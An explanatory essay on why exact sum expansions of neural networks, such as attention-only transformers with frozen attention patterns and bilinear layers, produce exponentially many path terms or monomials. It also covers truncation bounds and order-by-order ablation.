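# Why exact expansions of neural networks have too many terms to read

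## Networks whose output can be written as an exact sum

An exact expansion of a neural network is a sum of terms that equals the network's output with no error. Most networks have no useful exact expansion, because their layers contain functions that do not multiply out the way (a + b)(c + d) does. For a few families of networks, school algebra gives a useful one, and a person can examine any of its terms alone. But the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of layers, and for some networks even faster.

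Most people who want such lists work in mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a trained network's weights (the numbers inside it) to work out what the network computes. A sum suits that purpose because each term has a definite size, the terms add up to the whole output, and any interaction between two parts of the network appears as its own term.

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It produces one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The expansions below cover the computation only up to the logits.

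A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for that token. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in, and an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits. The final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and whatever each layer added. But what a later layer adds depends on what the earlier layers added, so this sum does not yet separate the contributions.

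Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. An attention-only transformer is a toy model without the MLP layers. It predicts text badly by modern standards, but its algebra is very simple. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out that algebra for models of up to two layers.

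### One attention layer, multiplied out

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Standard code joins the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting this matrix into blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products gives the same output.

A single head works in two stages. It first computes a query vector and a key vector at every position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The attention pattern is the table of these weights, which determine how much each position takes from itself and each earlier position. In the second stage, the head computes a value vector at every position, averages the value vectors using the weights, and multiplies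 the average by its output matrix. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head takes information from. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves and how it affects the position that receives it. Since the value and output matrices act one after the other, one can multiply them into a single OV matrix.

Now write E for the embedding matrix, U for the unembedding matrix, and H₁ and H₂ for the operations of two heads, each of which mixes positions according to its attention pattern and applies its OV matrix. A one-layer model with two heads is a product of three factors:

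U · (1 + H₁ + H₂) · E

The 1 stands for the residual stream, which carries the embedding past the layer unchanged. Multiplying out gives

UE + UH₁E + UH₂E

and that is the whole expansion, one direct term plus one term per head. A layer with twelve heads gives thirteen terms.

The direct term UE depends only on the current token. It is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and it can at best approximate bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. In a model that also has heads, the other terms represent part of the bigram statistics, and the direct term represents the rest.

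A head's term involves three tokens: the current one, an earlier one from which the head takes information, and a candidate for the next one. In an invented example, the current token is "in", the head gives a weight of 0.8 to an earlier "keep", and the entry for "keep" and "mind" in the head's table UME, where M is its OV matrix, is 3. The head then adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern, "keep … in mind", a skip-trigram. In their trained models they found many that take outside knowledge to decipher. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset". But by a summary statistic computed from the tables, ten of the twelve heads in one model mainly copied, raising the logit of the same token they had taken information from.

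The expansion also reveals mistakes in the model. The QK circuit relates the earlier token to the current one and the OV circuit relates the earlier token to the next one, but nothing in a single head relates all three. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

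Even here, the terms are few but very large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, and "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression. Softmax also makes the attention weights at each position sum to one, so another token that scores higher takes weight away from "keep" and weakens whatever the head would have moved from there. A one-layer model is therefore not literally a list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths, although the split into one direct term and one term per head remains correct.

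### Bilinear layers and their monomials

The second family of networks with exact expansions uses bilinear layers in place of ordinary MLP layers. An ordinary MLP layer applies an activation function to each of its internal values. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output can't be expanded term by term through such a function, since ReLU(a + b) does not generally equal ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). A bilinear layer has no activation function and instead multiplies two linear functions of the input element by element.

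One output of a small bilinear layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, might be

(x₁ + 2x₂) · (3x₁ − x₂)

Each part of the first bracket meets each part of the second, which gives four products: 3x₁², −x₁x₂, 6x₂x₁ and −2x₂². The middle two involve the same pair of inputs and merge, so the output is

3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂²

With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the brackets give 4 × 5 = 20 and the expansion gives 12 + 10 − 2 = 20. The two forms are equal for all inputs. Each term in the expansion, a product of input variables with a coefficient, is called a monomial.

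Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes out the general case. Every output of a bilinear layer is a sum over pairs of inputs, and the coefficient of each pair is a product of two weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, arrange the coefficients for one output in a square table called an interaction matrix. For the example above, the matrix has rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the sum of the two off-diagonal entries affects the output, so each can be replaced with their average, 2.5. Two layers with different weights can therefore have the same expansion and compute the same function.

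To include constants, Pearce and colleagues append an extra input that always equals 1, so that a bias (a constant added to a linear function) becomes one more weight. Changing the first bracket to (x₁ + 2x₂ + 1), for example, adds only 3x₁ − x₂ to the result. Increasing the number of inputs adds far more terms. A single bilinear layer with 768 inputs, a typical residual stream width in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, has 295,296 distinct monomials for each output.

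A bilinear layer computes a polynomial of its input, and composing polynomials gives another polynomial, so stacks of these layers also have exact expansions. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) describes the χ-net, an architecture based on this principle. It runs as an ordinary deep nonlinear network, but a researcher can analyse it as a network of linear operations on copies of the input.

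Bilinear layers seem to work fairly well. Sharkey cites comparisons by Noam Shazeer, at around 120 million parameters, in which they did at least as well per parameter as standard MLP layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU, a layer that also multiplies two linear functions of the input but first applies a nonlinear function to one of them. Pearce and colleagues found equal loss (prediction error) for equal training time, and marginally worse loss for equal data. But according to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), gated layers like SwiGLU remain the default in deployed language models. The survey adds that a layer with a nonlinear activation has no equivalent bilinear form, and that anyone who wants a bilinear layer has to train the model from scratch.

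### Exact on one input, or on all of them

The two families are exact in different senses. The bilinear expansion holds for every input, even one unlike the training data, because its coefficients come from the weights alone. In the attention expansion, each head's term contains an attention pattern that depends on the text. The equation holds for every text if we recompute the patterns each time, but every head's term still contains a softmax.

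Freezing the attention patterns removes the softmax. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice: the first run records all the attention patterns, and the second uses them as constants. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This function matches the network on the recorded text, but a different text would produce different attention patterns, so the same function would generally give the wrong logits.

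The same thing happens with a single number. Swish, the nonlinear function in SwiGLU, multiplies a number x by sigmoid(x), a factor between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the factor is about 0.88, so Swish gives about 1.76. If we freeze the factor at its value at x = 2, Swish becomes multiplication by a constant. The result is still exact at x = 2, but at x = 1 it is about 0.88 instead of 0.73.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze everything of this sort in full-size models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters. The model's final output vector then becomes a sum with one term per input token, each term a matrix times that token's embedding. The sum is exact up to rounding, with a relative error of about one part in a million at 32-bit precision and about one part in a thousand at 16-bit. Golden states that the matrices hold only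 at the input that produced them and fail even for nearby inputs, so each text requires a new set.

Another drawback of freezing is that it takes the attention patterns as given. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls freezing "a standard approach" and applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, together with trained substitutes for the MLP layers and correction terms for the substitutes' errors. The resulting account matched the model's outputs exactly on the chosen prompt. It could show what information moved between positions, but not why the heads moved it. When a smaller model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" appeared to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its influence ran mainly through the attention patterns, which their method leaves out.

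Layer normalisation raises a similar problem. Before each layer, it subtracts the average from the residual stream vector, divides by a measure of the vector's spread, and applies learned weights. Everything except the division is linear plus a constant, so the neighbouring matrices can absorb it. The division scales the whole vector by a number that depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues treat that number as a variable weight on all the terms that pass through the normalisation. It can be frozen along with the attention patterns, but terms that pass through different layers then become hard to compare.

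The alternative is to remove the parts that are hard to expand. Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalisation from every size of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and the largest model's loss rose by only 0.03. An expansion of the altered model is exact for that model but only approximates the original. The altered model also still contains softmax, which has to be replaced as well to make a transformer polynomial throughout. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, do this by computing two attention patterns without softmax and multiplying them element by element.

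Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, tested the replacement in models of about 500 million parameters. The version with bilinear layers and polynomial attention needed about 4% more batches of training data to reach the same loss. I would not rely heavily on that figure, because it comes from a handful of runs, the polynomial version had more parameters, and Riggs puts the plausible range at 15% worse to 10% better. These models also normalise their queries and keys with a non-polynomial function, so a small part of each model falls outside the exact expansion.

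### Order and degree

A path is a route from input to output that, at each layer, either passes through one of the layer's parts or skips the layer along the residual stream. Each path gives one term. The order of a path is the number of attention heads or layers it passes through, so the direct term has order 0 and a single head's term has order 1. The degree of a monomial is the number of input variables multiplied together in it, counting repeats, so 5x₁x₂ and 3x₁² both have degree 2.

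A term's degree need not rise with its order. In a two-layer attention-only model, a head in the second layer can move information that a head in the first layer has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting term a virtual attention head. If both heads take information from the previous token, the virtual head takes it from two tokens back. Its path has order 2, but with frozen attention patterns the term is still linear in the tokens, so its degree is 1. A path through fifty heads with frozen patterns also gives a term of degree 1.

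Each polynomial attention head has two patterns, and each pattern multiplies a query by a key. Together the patterns use the input four times, and the value vector uses it a fifth time. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note, one such head is a polynomial of degree 5, although a path through it has order 1.

| Term | Order | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|
| Direct term | 0 | 1 |
| One head, frozen pattern | 1 | 1 |
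| Virtual attention head from two heads, frozen patterns | 2 | 1 |
| One bilinear layer | 1 | 2 |
| Two bilinear layers in succession | 2 | 4 |
| One head with polynomial attention | 1 | 5 |

In a model with both attention heads and bilinear layers, a path branches at each bilinear layer because the layer uses its input twice. Sharkey expanded a one-layer transformer in which a bilinear layer follows the attention heads. Each copy of the bilinear layer's input can come straight from the embedding or through any one of the heads. With twelve heads, each copy has thirteen possible sources, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. Another thirteen terms bypass the bilinear layer, for a total of 182. A term in which both copies come through heads passes through three parts of the network and, with frozen attention patterns, has degree 2. Sharkey's formula still contains the softmax patterns, so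 its terms become fixed polynomials only for one input at a time. Sharkey left the expansions for two or more layers as "lengthy exercises for the reader".

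## How the number of terms grows

Multiplying out a deep network produces one term for every combination of choices, with one choice at each layer. In an attention-only transformer with frozen attention patterns, a path either skips a layer or goes through one of its heads. If every layer has H heads, there are 1 + H choices per layer, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)^L paths, each giving one term.

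### Paths through frozen attention

A path of order k goes through one head in each of k layers. There are C(L, k) ways to choose k of the L layers and H^k ways to choose one of the H heads in each, so there are C(L, k) · H^k paths of order k. Two layers of twelve heads have one direct path, 2 × 12 = 24 paths through a single head and 12 × 12 = 144 paths through two heads, for a total of 169, or 13².

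This formula appears in *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), which Elhage and colleagues credit with deriving the same structure. Dong and colleagues also counted the paths in a network without a residual stream. Vectors can't skip a layer in such a network, so every path goes through one head in each layer and only H^L paths remain. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) uses this smaller count and labels each path by its list of heads.

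Twelve layers of twelve heads, the shape of the smallest GPT-2, give 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. Someone who read one path per second would need about 740,000 years. The paths divide by order as follows:

| Order | Number of paths | Share of all paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | almost none |
| 1 | 144 | almost none |
| 2 | 9,504 | almost none |
| 3 | 380,160 | almost none |
| 4 to 9 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 6% |
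| 10 | 4.1 × 10¹² | 18% |
| 11 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 38% |
| 12 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 38% |

About three quarters of the paths have order 11 or 12. The reason is that only one of the thirteen choices at each layer is to skip it, so a path picked at random skips about one layer in the whole model. The paths that a person could most easily follow, those through two heads or fewer, make up about one in 2.4 billion. (How much the other paths contribute to the output is a separate matter, which no count can settle.)

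At any fixed order, the growth is fairly mild. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of ordinary heads grows linearly with the number of layers, the number of virtual heads made from two heads grows quadratically, and the number made from three grows cubically. Going from 12 layers to 24 raises the number of two-head paths from 9,504 to 39,744. But a deeper model also allows higher orders, so the total number of paths is squared, from 13¹² to 13²⁴.

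GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020, has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each. An attention-only model with the same number of layers and heads would have 97⁹⁶ paths, about 5 × 10¹⁹⁰.

The number of terms depends on how finely the network is divided. If each layer is a single block, a path can either go through the block or skip it. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts 2^L paths in a residual network with L layers whose blocks are all linear. That is 4,096 paths for 12 layers and about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96. If nothing is multiplied out, the output is the sum of the embedding and one contribution per layer, which has only L + 1 terms.

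The paths also share heads. In the model with twelve layers of twelve heads, each head lies on 13¹¹ paths, or about 1.8 trillion, so the full list repeats the same 144 heads in different combinations.

### Expanding the attention scores as well

Freezing the attention patterns leaves out why a head takes information from a particular position. From the second layer on, this depends partly on earlier heads. A second-layer head computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that contains the first layer's output, so its attention scores have their own expansion.

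Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for a later head to use an earlier head's output. It can enter the later head's query (Q-composition), its key (K-composition) or its value (V-composition). The virtual attention heads come from V-composition, the only one of the three that appears as separate terms when the attention patterns are frozen.

Softmax has to go before anyone can count these terms. *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (2025) points out that softmax corresponds in theory to a polynomial of infinite degree, so a list of its terms would never end. Without softmax, a head multiplies a query by a key and uses the product as the weight on a value. All three are linear functions of the residual stream. If the residual stream is a sum of T terms when it reaches the layer, the query can come from any of the T terms, and so can the key and the value. That makes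 T³ products per head. The layer also passes on the T terms it received, so

T(next) = T + H · T³

The embedding is a single term, so T starts at 1. With one head per layer, the number of terms is

- 2 after one layer,
- 10 after two,
- 1,010 after three,
- 1,030,302,010 after four.

A fifth layer brings the count to about 10²⁷. Each added layer roughly cubes the count, so its number of digits about triples. With frozen patterns, each added layer only multiplies the count by 1 + H.

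Taylor (2024) derives the ten terms for two layers by hand, using diagrams, in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*. Three of the ten involve no composition: the direct term, the first layer alone and the second layer alone. Another three have one composition each, through the query, the key or the value. The last four combine two or all three of these compositions. Freezing the patterns would merge the ten into four, because it groups together all the ways a second-layer pattern could have arisen.

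One of the single compositions lets a model continue a repeated phrase. Suppose a text contains "The quick brown fox" and later "the quick brown". A first-layer head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "fox" also contains information about "brown". At the end of the text, a second-layer head's query for "brown" matches the key at the position of "fox". The head then copies information about "fox" to the end of the text, which raises the logit of "fox" as the next token. Taylor builds a toy version of this mechanism, known as an induction head, as a single K-composition term. Freezing the attention patterns would show that the second head took information from "fox", but not that an earlier head had made the match possible.

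Taylor warns that the ten-term expansion is not strictly true of an ordinary transformer, because softmax and layer normalisation do not act on each term separately. He also recommends giving each combination of heads its own term. With twelve heads per layer, the formula above then gives 13 terms after one layer, 26,377 after two and about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ after three. Three layers with expanded scores therefore have more terms than twelve layers with frozen patterns. Taylor describes the growth as exponential in the number of layers, but the number of terms in this expansion grows faster than that.

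For other layers, only the exponent changes. The polynomial attention head of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues uses its input five times, so T³ becomes T⁵. With one such head per layer, there are 2 terms after the first layer, 34 after the second and about 45 million after the third.

A bilinear layer turns T terms into T + T², which accounts for the 182 terms of Sharkey's one-layer transformer with twelve heads. The same formula applies to the bilinear layers of deeper versions. With the attention patterns still frozen, the second attention layer turns 182 terms into 2,366, and the second bilinear layer turns those into 5,600,322. A third pair of layers brings the total to about 5 × 10¹⁵.

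Standard MLP layers have no exact expansion of this sort, but Chen and colleagues obtain an approximate one by replacing each layer with jets, which generalise truncated Taylor series (polynomials that closely match a function near a chosen point). The expansion again has 2^L paths, plus a remainder that in general does not disappear however many Taylor terms one keeps. They add that splitting the paths further by degree could make the count grow faster than exponentially.

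### Counting monomials

We can also count only the distinct products of input variables in the output, ignoring the routes through the network that produce them. The polynomial's degree limits the number of these products. A bilinear layer with a residual connection can double the degree of its input, so L layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2^L. Softmax-free attention multiplies three copies of its input, so L layers give a degree of up to 3^L.

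With d input variables, the number of monomials of degree at most D is

C(d + D, D)

A monomial of degree at most D can be built by filling D slots, each with either a variable or the constant 1. The order of the slots does not matter, so the formula counts the ways to choose D items from d + 1 kinds with repeats allowed. For two variables and degree 2, it gives C(4, 2) = 6 monomials: 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂².

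Small images make a good test case. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for datasets of handwritten digits, has 784 input variables. Each output of a network of residual bilinear layers can then contain:

| Bilinear layers | Highest degree | Possible monomials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 308,505 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 8 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ |

These are upper limits, since some coefficients may be zero. The coefficients also can't vary independently, because far fewer weights determine them. If each layer multiplies two linear functions with 784 outputs each, three layers have about 3.7 million weights, or one for every trillion coefficients of a single output. Running the network takes little computation because it computes the output directly from the weights, without expanding the polynomial.

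Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021) found the same growth in *NN2Poly*, which converts ordinary MLPs into polynomials. Their method replaces each activation function with a truncated Taylor series, so the polynomial generally only approximates the network. They count the monomials of each degree, and these counts add up to C(d + D, D).

Morala and colleagues give an example in which a network has four hidden layers and the method approximates each activation function with a cubic polynomial. The degrees multiply, so the final polynomial has degree 3⁴ = 81, which they call "obviously excessive" if the data contain only quadratic relationships. With just ten input variables, a polynomial of degree 81 can have about 6 × 10¹² monomials. Morala and colleagues object that such a polynomial quickly becomes infeasible to compute for deep networks and that its coefficients become less useful for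 interpretation when there are too many.

The problem also comes up outside interpretation, in linear attention, a family of methods that avoid computing the full table of attention weights. Some of these methods replace softmax with a polynomial. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) notes that the exact version needs a list of all the monomials of degree p, whose length grows as d^p, where d is the number of variables. This formula counts x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ separately. For 784 variables and degree 2, it gives 614,656 entries, and merging the duplicates leaves 307,720. Merging helps more at higher degrees. At degree 8 it shortens the list by a factor of nearly 40,000, but more than 10¹⁸ monomials remain.

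### Why the two counts differ

The smallest possible residual bilinear layer has one input and computes x + x². Two of them in succession give

(x + x²) + (x + x²)²

The first bracket contributes two terms and the squared bracket contributes four: x·x, x·x², x²·x and x²·x². That makes six terms in the path expansion, as the formula T + T² predicts. But x·x is the same monomial as the x² in the first bracket, and x·x² is the same as x²·x. After merging, the result is

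x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴

This polynomial has only four monomials. Its coefficients add up to six because each one is the number of terms that merged into its monomial. Three layers give 42 terms, which merge into 8 monomials, and ten layers give about 3 × 10²⁰⁸ terms, which merge into 1,024.

With several variables, the merging is harder to track. Morala and colleagues work through the monomial x₁²x₂x₃. A layer that multiplies monomials from the previous layer could produce it by copying it whole, by multiplying x₁² by x₂x₃, or by multiplying x₁x₂ by x₁x₃. There are eleven ways in all, though a given layer may not allow every one. To find the monomial's coefficient, the method has to add the contributions from all the ways the layer allows. These contributions can have opposite signs and cancel, so a monomial can have a coefficient of zero even when parts of the network produce it.

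There can also be fewer path terms than monomials. In the 784-pixel example, a single bilinear layer has two terms in the path expansion, one that skips the layer and one that goes through it. The second expands into up to 307,720 monomials, one for each pair of pixels, including each pixel paired with itself. After two layers there are 6 path terms and up to 1.6 × 10¹⁰ monomials. It takes thirteen layers for the path terms to outnumber the possible monomials.

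So which list is longer depends largely on the number of inputs. The number of possible monomials depends heavily on it, while the number of path terms is unaffected because a path treats the whole input as one vector. For a fixed number of inputs, though, the number of monomials grows more slowly than the number of path terms in very deep networks. Once the degree is much larger than the number of inputs, d, doubling the degree multiplies the number of monomials by at most about 2^d. This factor is enormous for 784 inputs, but it stops growing with depth, whereas the number of path terms keeps squaring.

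The two lists also contain different information. A monomial's coefficient measures how strongly a particular combination of inputs affects the output, but the merging removes the record of which parts of the network were responsible. A path term shows which parts were involved but doesn't separate the combinations of inputs. A researcher who wanted both would have to split every path term into its monomials without merging any, which would produce a list longer than either of the other two.

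### Routes over token positions

In a language model, information also moves between token positions, which the path counts above leave out. A path through two heads specifies the heads but not the positions. The first head moves information from one position to the same position or a later one, and the second head then reads it from there.

With frozen patterns, each choice of positions can become its own term. Take the final position of a text of 1,000 tokens. A path through one head has 1,000 possible sources. For a path through two heads, there are 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 ways to choose the source and the stop in between. The two-layer model with twelve heads per layer then goes from 169 terms to

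1 + 24 × 1,000 + 144 × 500,500 = 72,096,001

A path of order k has C(n + k − 1, k) routes to position n. At 1,000 tokens, a single path through twelve heads has about 2 × 10²⁷ routes. *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) counts routes in the same way, but only from the first token and without distinguishing the heads. By its count, the number of routes that reach position l is 1, then l, then l(l + 1)/2 at successive levels of the network.

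Most of these terms are easy to remove by adding them together. As Elhage and colleagues describe, multiplying the attention patterns of two heads sums over all the intermediate positions and gives the virtual head a single attention pattern. The two-layer model then needs one term for each path and source token, or 168,001 terms. Adding up the paths too leaves one term per token, the form Golden used. At 1,000 tokens, even the 2.3 × 10¹³ paths of the twelve-layer model merge into 1,000 terms. Each term gives the total effect of one token but no longer shows which heads carried it.

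Such a simple merger isn't possible once the attention scores are expanded, because the weights then depend on the tokens at several positions. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) analysed attention without softmax, activation functions or normalisation. Each layer uses three copies of its input, each copy contains all the sums over positions from the earlier layers, and the layer adds one new sum. There are therefore 1, 4 and 13 sums after one, two and three layers, and (3^L − 1)/2 after L layers.

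In their network every position can draw on every other position, so each sum runs over the whole text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one layer adds up 1,000 contributions at each output position, two layers add up 10¹² and three layers add up 10³⁹. These figures do not count each head's contributions separately. They also leave out the residual connections, which would add more terms. Levine and colleagues deal with those connections in an appendix.

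## Truncation: keeping only the low-order terms

In the model with twelve layers of twelve heads, only 9,649 of the 2.3 × 10¹³ paths go through two heads or fewer, which is few enough for a patient person to read. Truncation keeps these low-order paths and drops the rest, which is safe only if the dropped terms add up to little. Their sum could be large even if each term is tiny, because there are trillions of them.

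### A simple bound

Treat each layer as a single block with frozen attention patterns. Suppose that what it adds to the residual stream is never more than *a* times as large as what it receives. A path through k layers then gives a term at most a^k times as large as the embedding. A twelve-layer model has C(12, k) such paths, so the sizes of all its terms, relative to the embedding, add up to at most

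1 + 12a + 66a² + … + a¹² = (1 + a)¹²

The first three entries are orders 0, 1 and 2. Their share of the total depends heavily on *a*:

| a | Orders 0 to 2 | All orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 3.14 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 6.04 | 8.92 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 129.7 | 18% |
| 1 | 79 | 4,096 | 2% |

The bound is therefore reassuring when each layer changes the residual stream only slightly, but it is useless if a layer's update can be as large as its input.

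A cutoff that works for a shallow network can fail for a deep one with the same a. With 96 layers and a = 0.1, orders 0 to 2 hold only about 0.6% of the total. Keeping 90% would require terms up to about order 12, and order 12 alone has 6 × 10¹⁴ paths, even without splitting the layers into heads. In general, the largest contributions come from around order L · a/(1 + a), which grows in proportion to the number of layers, L.

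These figures add up the sizes of the terms and ignore their directions. Terms that point in opposite directions cancel, so the true error can be much smaller than the bound. For example, suppose a twelve-layer network has a residual stream that is a single number, starting at 1, and each layer adds −0.5 times the number it receives. The sizes of the terms above order 2 add up to about 106, but their signs alternate, so the terms themselves sum to about −11.5. The true error is therefore about a ninth of the bound. Truncating at order 2 still fails badly, because it drops the terms that would have cancelled nearly all of the low-order sum, giving 11.5 when the network's output is 0.5¹², or about 0.0002.

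In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If all the terms were unrelated, the dropped ones at a = 0.5 would have a combined length of about 2.5 instead of 106. But the output would have a length of only about 3.8, so the error would still be two thirds as long as the output.

Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons in trained networks free up space in the residual stream by adding the negative of what an earlier layer put there. The Alignment Forum post *an adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory* analyses a removal of this kind. Suppose one head adds a vector v and a later head responds by adding −v. The first vector is an order-1 term and the second is an order-2 term, so an expansion that stops at order 1 keeps v even though the network removed it.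 Direct logit attribution, a common technique that applies the unembedding matrix directly to one component's output, also counts v despite its removal.

### Measuring an order without listing its terms

The bound can be so far off that it is better to measure what each order does. Elhage and colleagues had reason to do this in their two-layer model because, although no single virtual attention head looked important, twelve heads per layer give 144 virtual heads, which might still matter together.

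The usual test is ablation: remove part of a network and see how much worse its predictions get. This is easy for something that the network computes explicitly, but a virtual head exists only in the multiplied-out equation. Running the multiplied-out version with some terms missing would be very slow, and exponentially slower in deeper models. Elhage and colleagues found that they could run the ordinary model several times instead:

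1. Run the model and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. This time, add the outputs saved in the previous run to the residual stream, and save the new outputs for the next run.
4. Repeat step 3, letting in one more order each time.

In the second run, every head receives only the embedding. The logits therefore contain only the direct term (order 0), and the saved outputs are the terms of order 1. In the third run, those saved outputs go into the residual stream, so the logits contain terms of orders 0 and 1. The later heads receive order-1 terms from the earlier ones, so the outputs saved in this run contain terms of orders 1 and 2.

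A small example shows the arithmetic. Let the residual stream be a single number that starts at 1, with three layers that each compute half of the number they receive:

| Run | Amounts added by the three layers | Final number | Orders included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Fourth | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 3.25 | 0 to 2 |
| Fifth | 0.5, 0.75, 1.125 | 3.375 | 0 to 3 |

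The last value, 1.5³, is the output of the full network. The first run already gives the loss with all orders included, so a twelve-layer model needs only thirteen runs to cover all 2.3 × 10¹³ paths.

The difference in loss between successive runs is the marginal effect of the newly added order, meaning what it contributes on top of the lower orders. This is not the same as what it would contribute alone, because the loss also involves the softmax function and so, unlike the logits, is not a sum of terms.

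In the two-layer model, the virtual heads had a fairly small marginal effect, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that anyone trying to understand the model should focus on the direct term and the individual heads. When they split the individual heads by layer, they found that the second layer's terms deserved most of the attention.

I think this result is easy to overinterpret, because the first layer still affects the second layer's attention patterns. An induction head, for example, relies on a first-layer head to find the right position. When the patterns are frozen, the induction head's term has order 1 even though its pattern depends on that first-layer head. If the patterns were recomputed without the first layer, the induction head would no longer take information from the right position. Elhage and colleagues state that the test covers only V-composition, and that variants of the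 algorithm could isolate Q- and K-composition, which act on the patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach and explains attention patterns through interactions between features, the properties that a model represents internally.

Elhage and colleagues later corrected a diagram of the two-layer model that had shown significant composition of only one kind, K-composition with a single first-layer head. The error came from a bug in their code for measuring the size of a product of matrices. To save time, the code rearranged the matrices in a way that preserves some properties of the product but not its size. The corrected diagram shows more composition, and two of the induction heads also depend on a head that takes information from the last several tokens. The bug affected only that diagram, so the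 ablation result stands. They had meant the ablation as a double check on the diagram, but their argument now depends on it more.

The result also comes from a single small model. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger transformers, partly because there are so many and partly because they can do useful things with few resources. For example, a head that finds the subject of a clause could combine with one that finds the previous clause.

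### Long paths in deeper networks

Researchers had already asked which paths matter in much deeper networks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers made of blocks that add their results to a running value, as transformer layers do. Their main example had 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks, which gives 2⁵⁴ paths. Deleting a single block from the trained network made no noticeable difference, except for a few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. By contrast, deleting any layer from VGG, a network without skip connections, reduced it to guessing. With ten blocks deleted, the residual network still had an error rate of only about 20%, although just one path in a thousand remained. (The paper gives one in a million, which looks like a slip, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.)

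Veit and colleagues then measured how much each path contributes to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. They ran the network forward as usual, but on the backward pass they sent the gradient through k randomly chosen blocks and skipped the rest. Over 1,000 measurements for each k, the gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. Because there are far more long paths than short ones, they multiplied the average gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length. Most of the gradient came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep, or 5 to 17 blocks.

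The formula behind the bound gives almost the same range. If going through a block multiplies the gradient by about 0.26, then 54 blocks give a total of (1 + 0.26)⁵⁴, and about 95% of it comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. These paths are short compared with the whole network and make up less than half a percent of all paths. But there are still about 8 × 10¹³ of them, so a sum over only these paths is still too long to read.

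The result also concerns training more than prediction. The blocks in these residual networks contain ReLU, so, as Chen and colleagues note, the gradient splits into 2⁵⁴ paths but the output does not. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes later attempts to give the view of a residual network as a collection of shallower networks a more rigorous mathematical basis.

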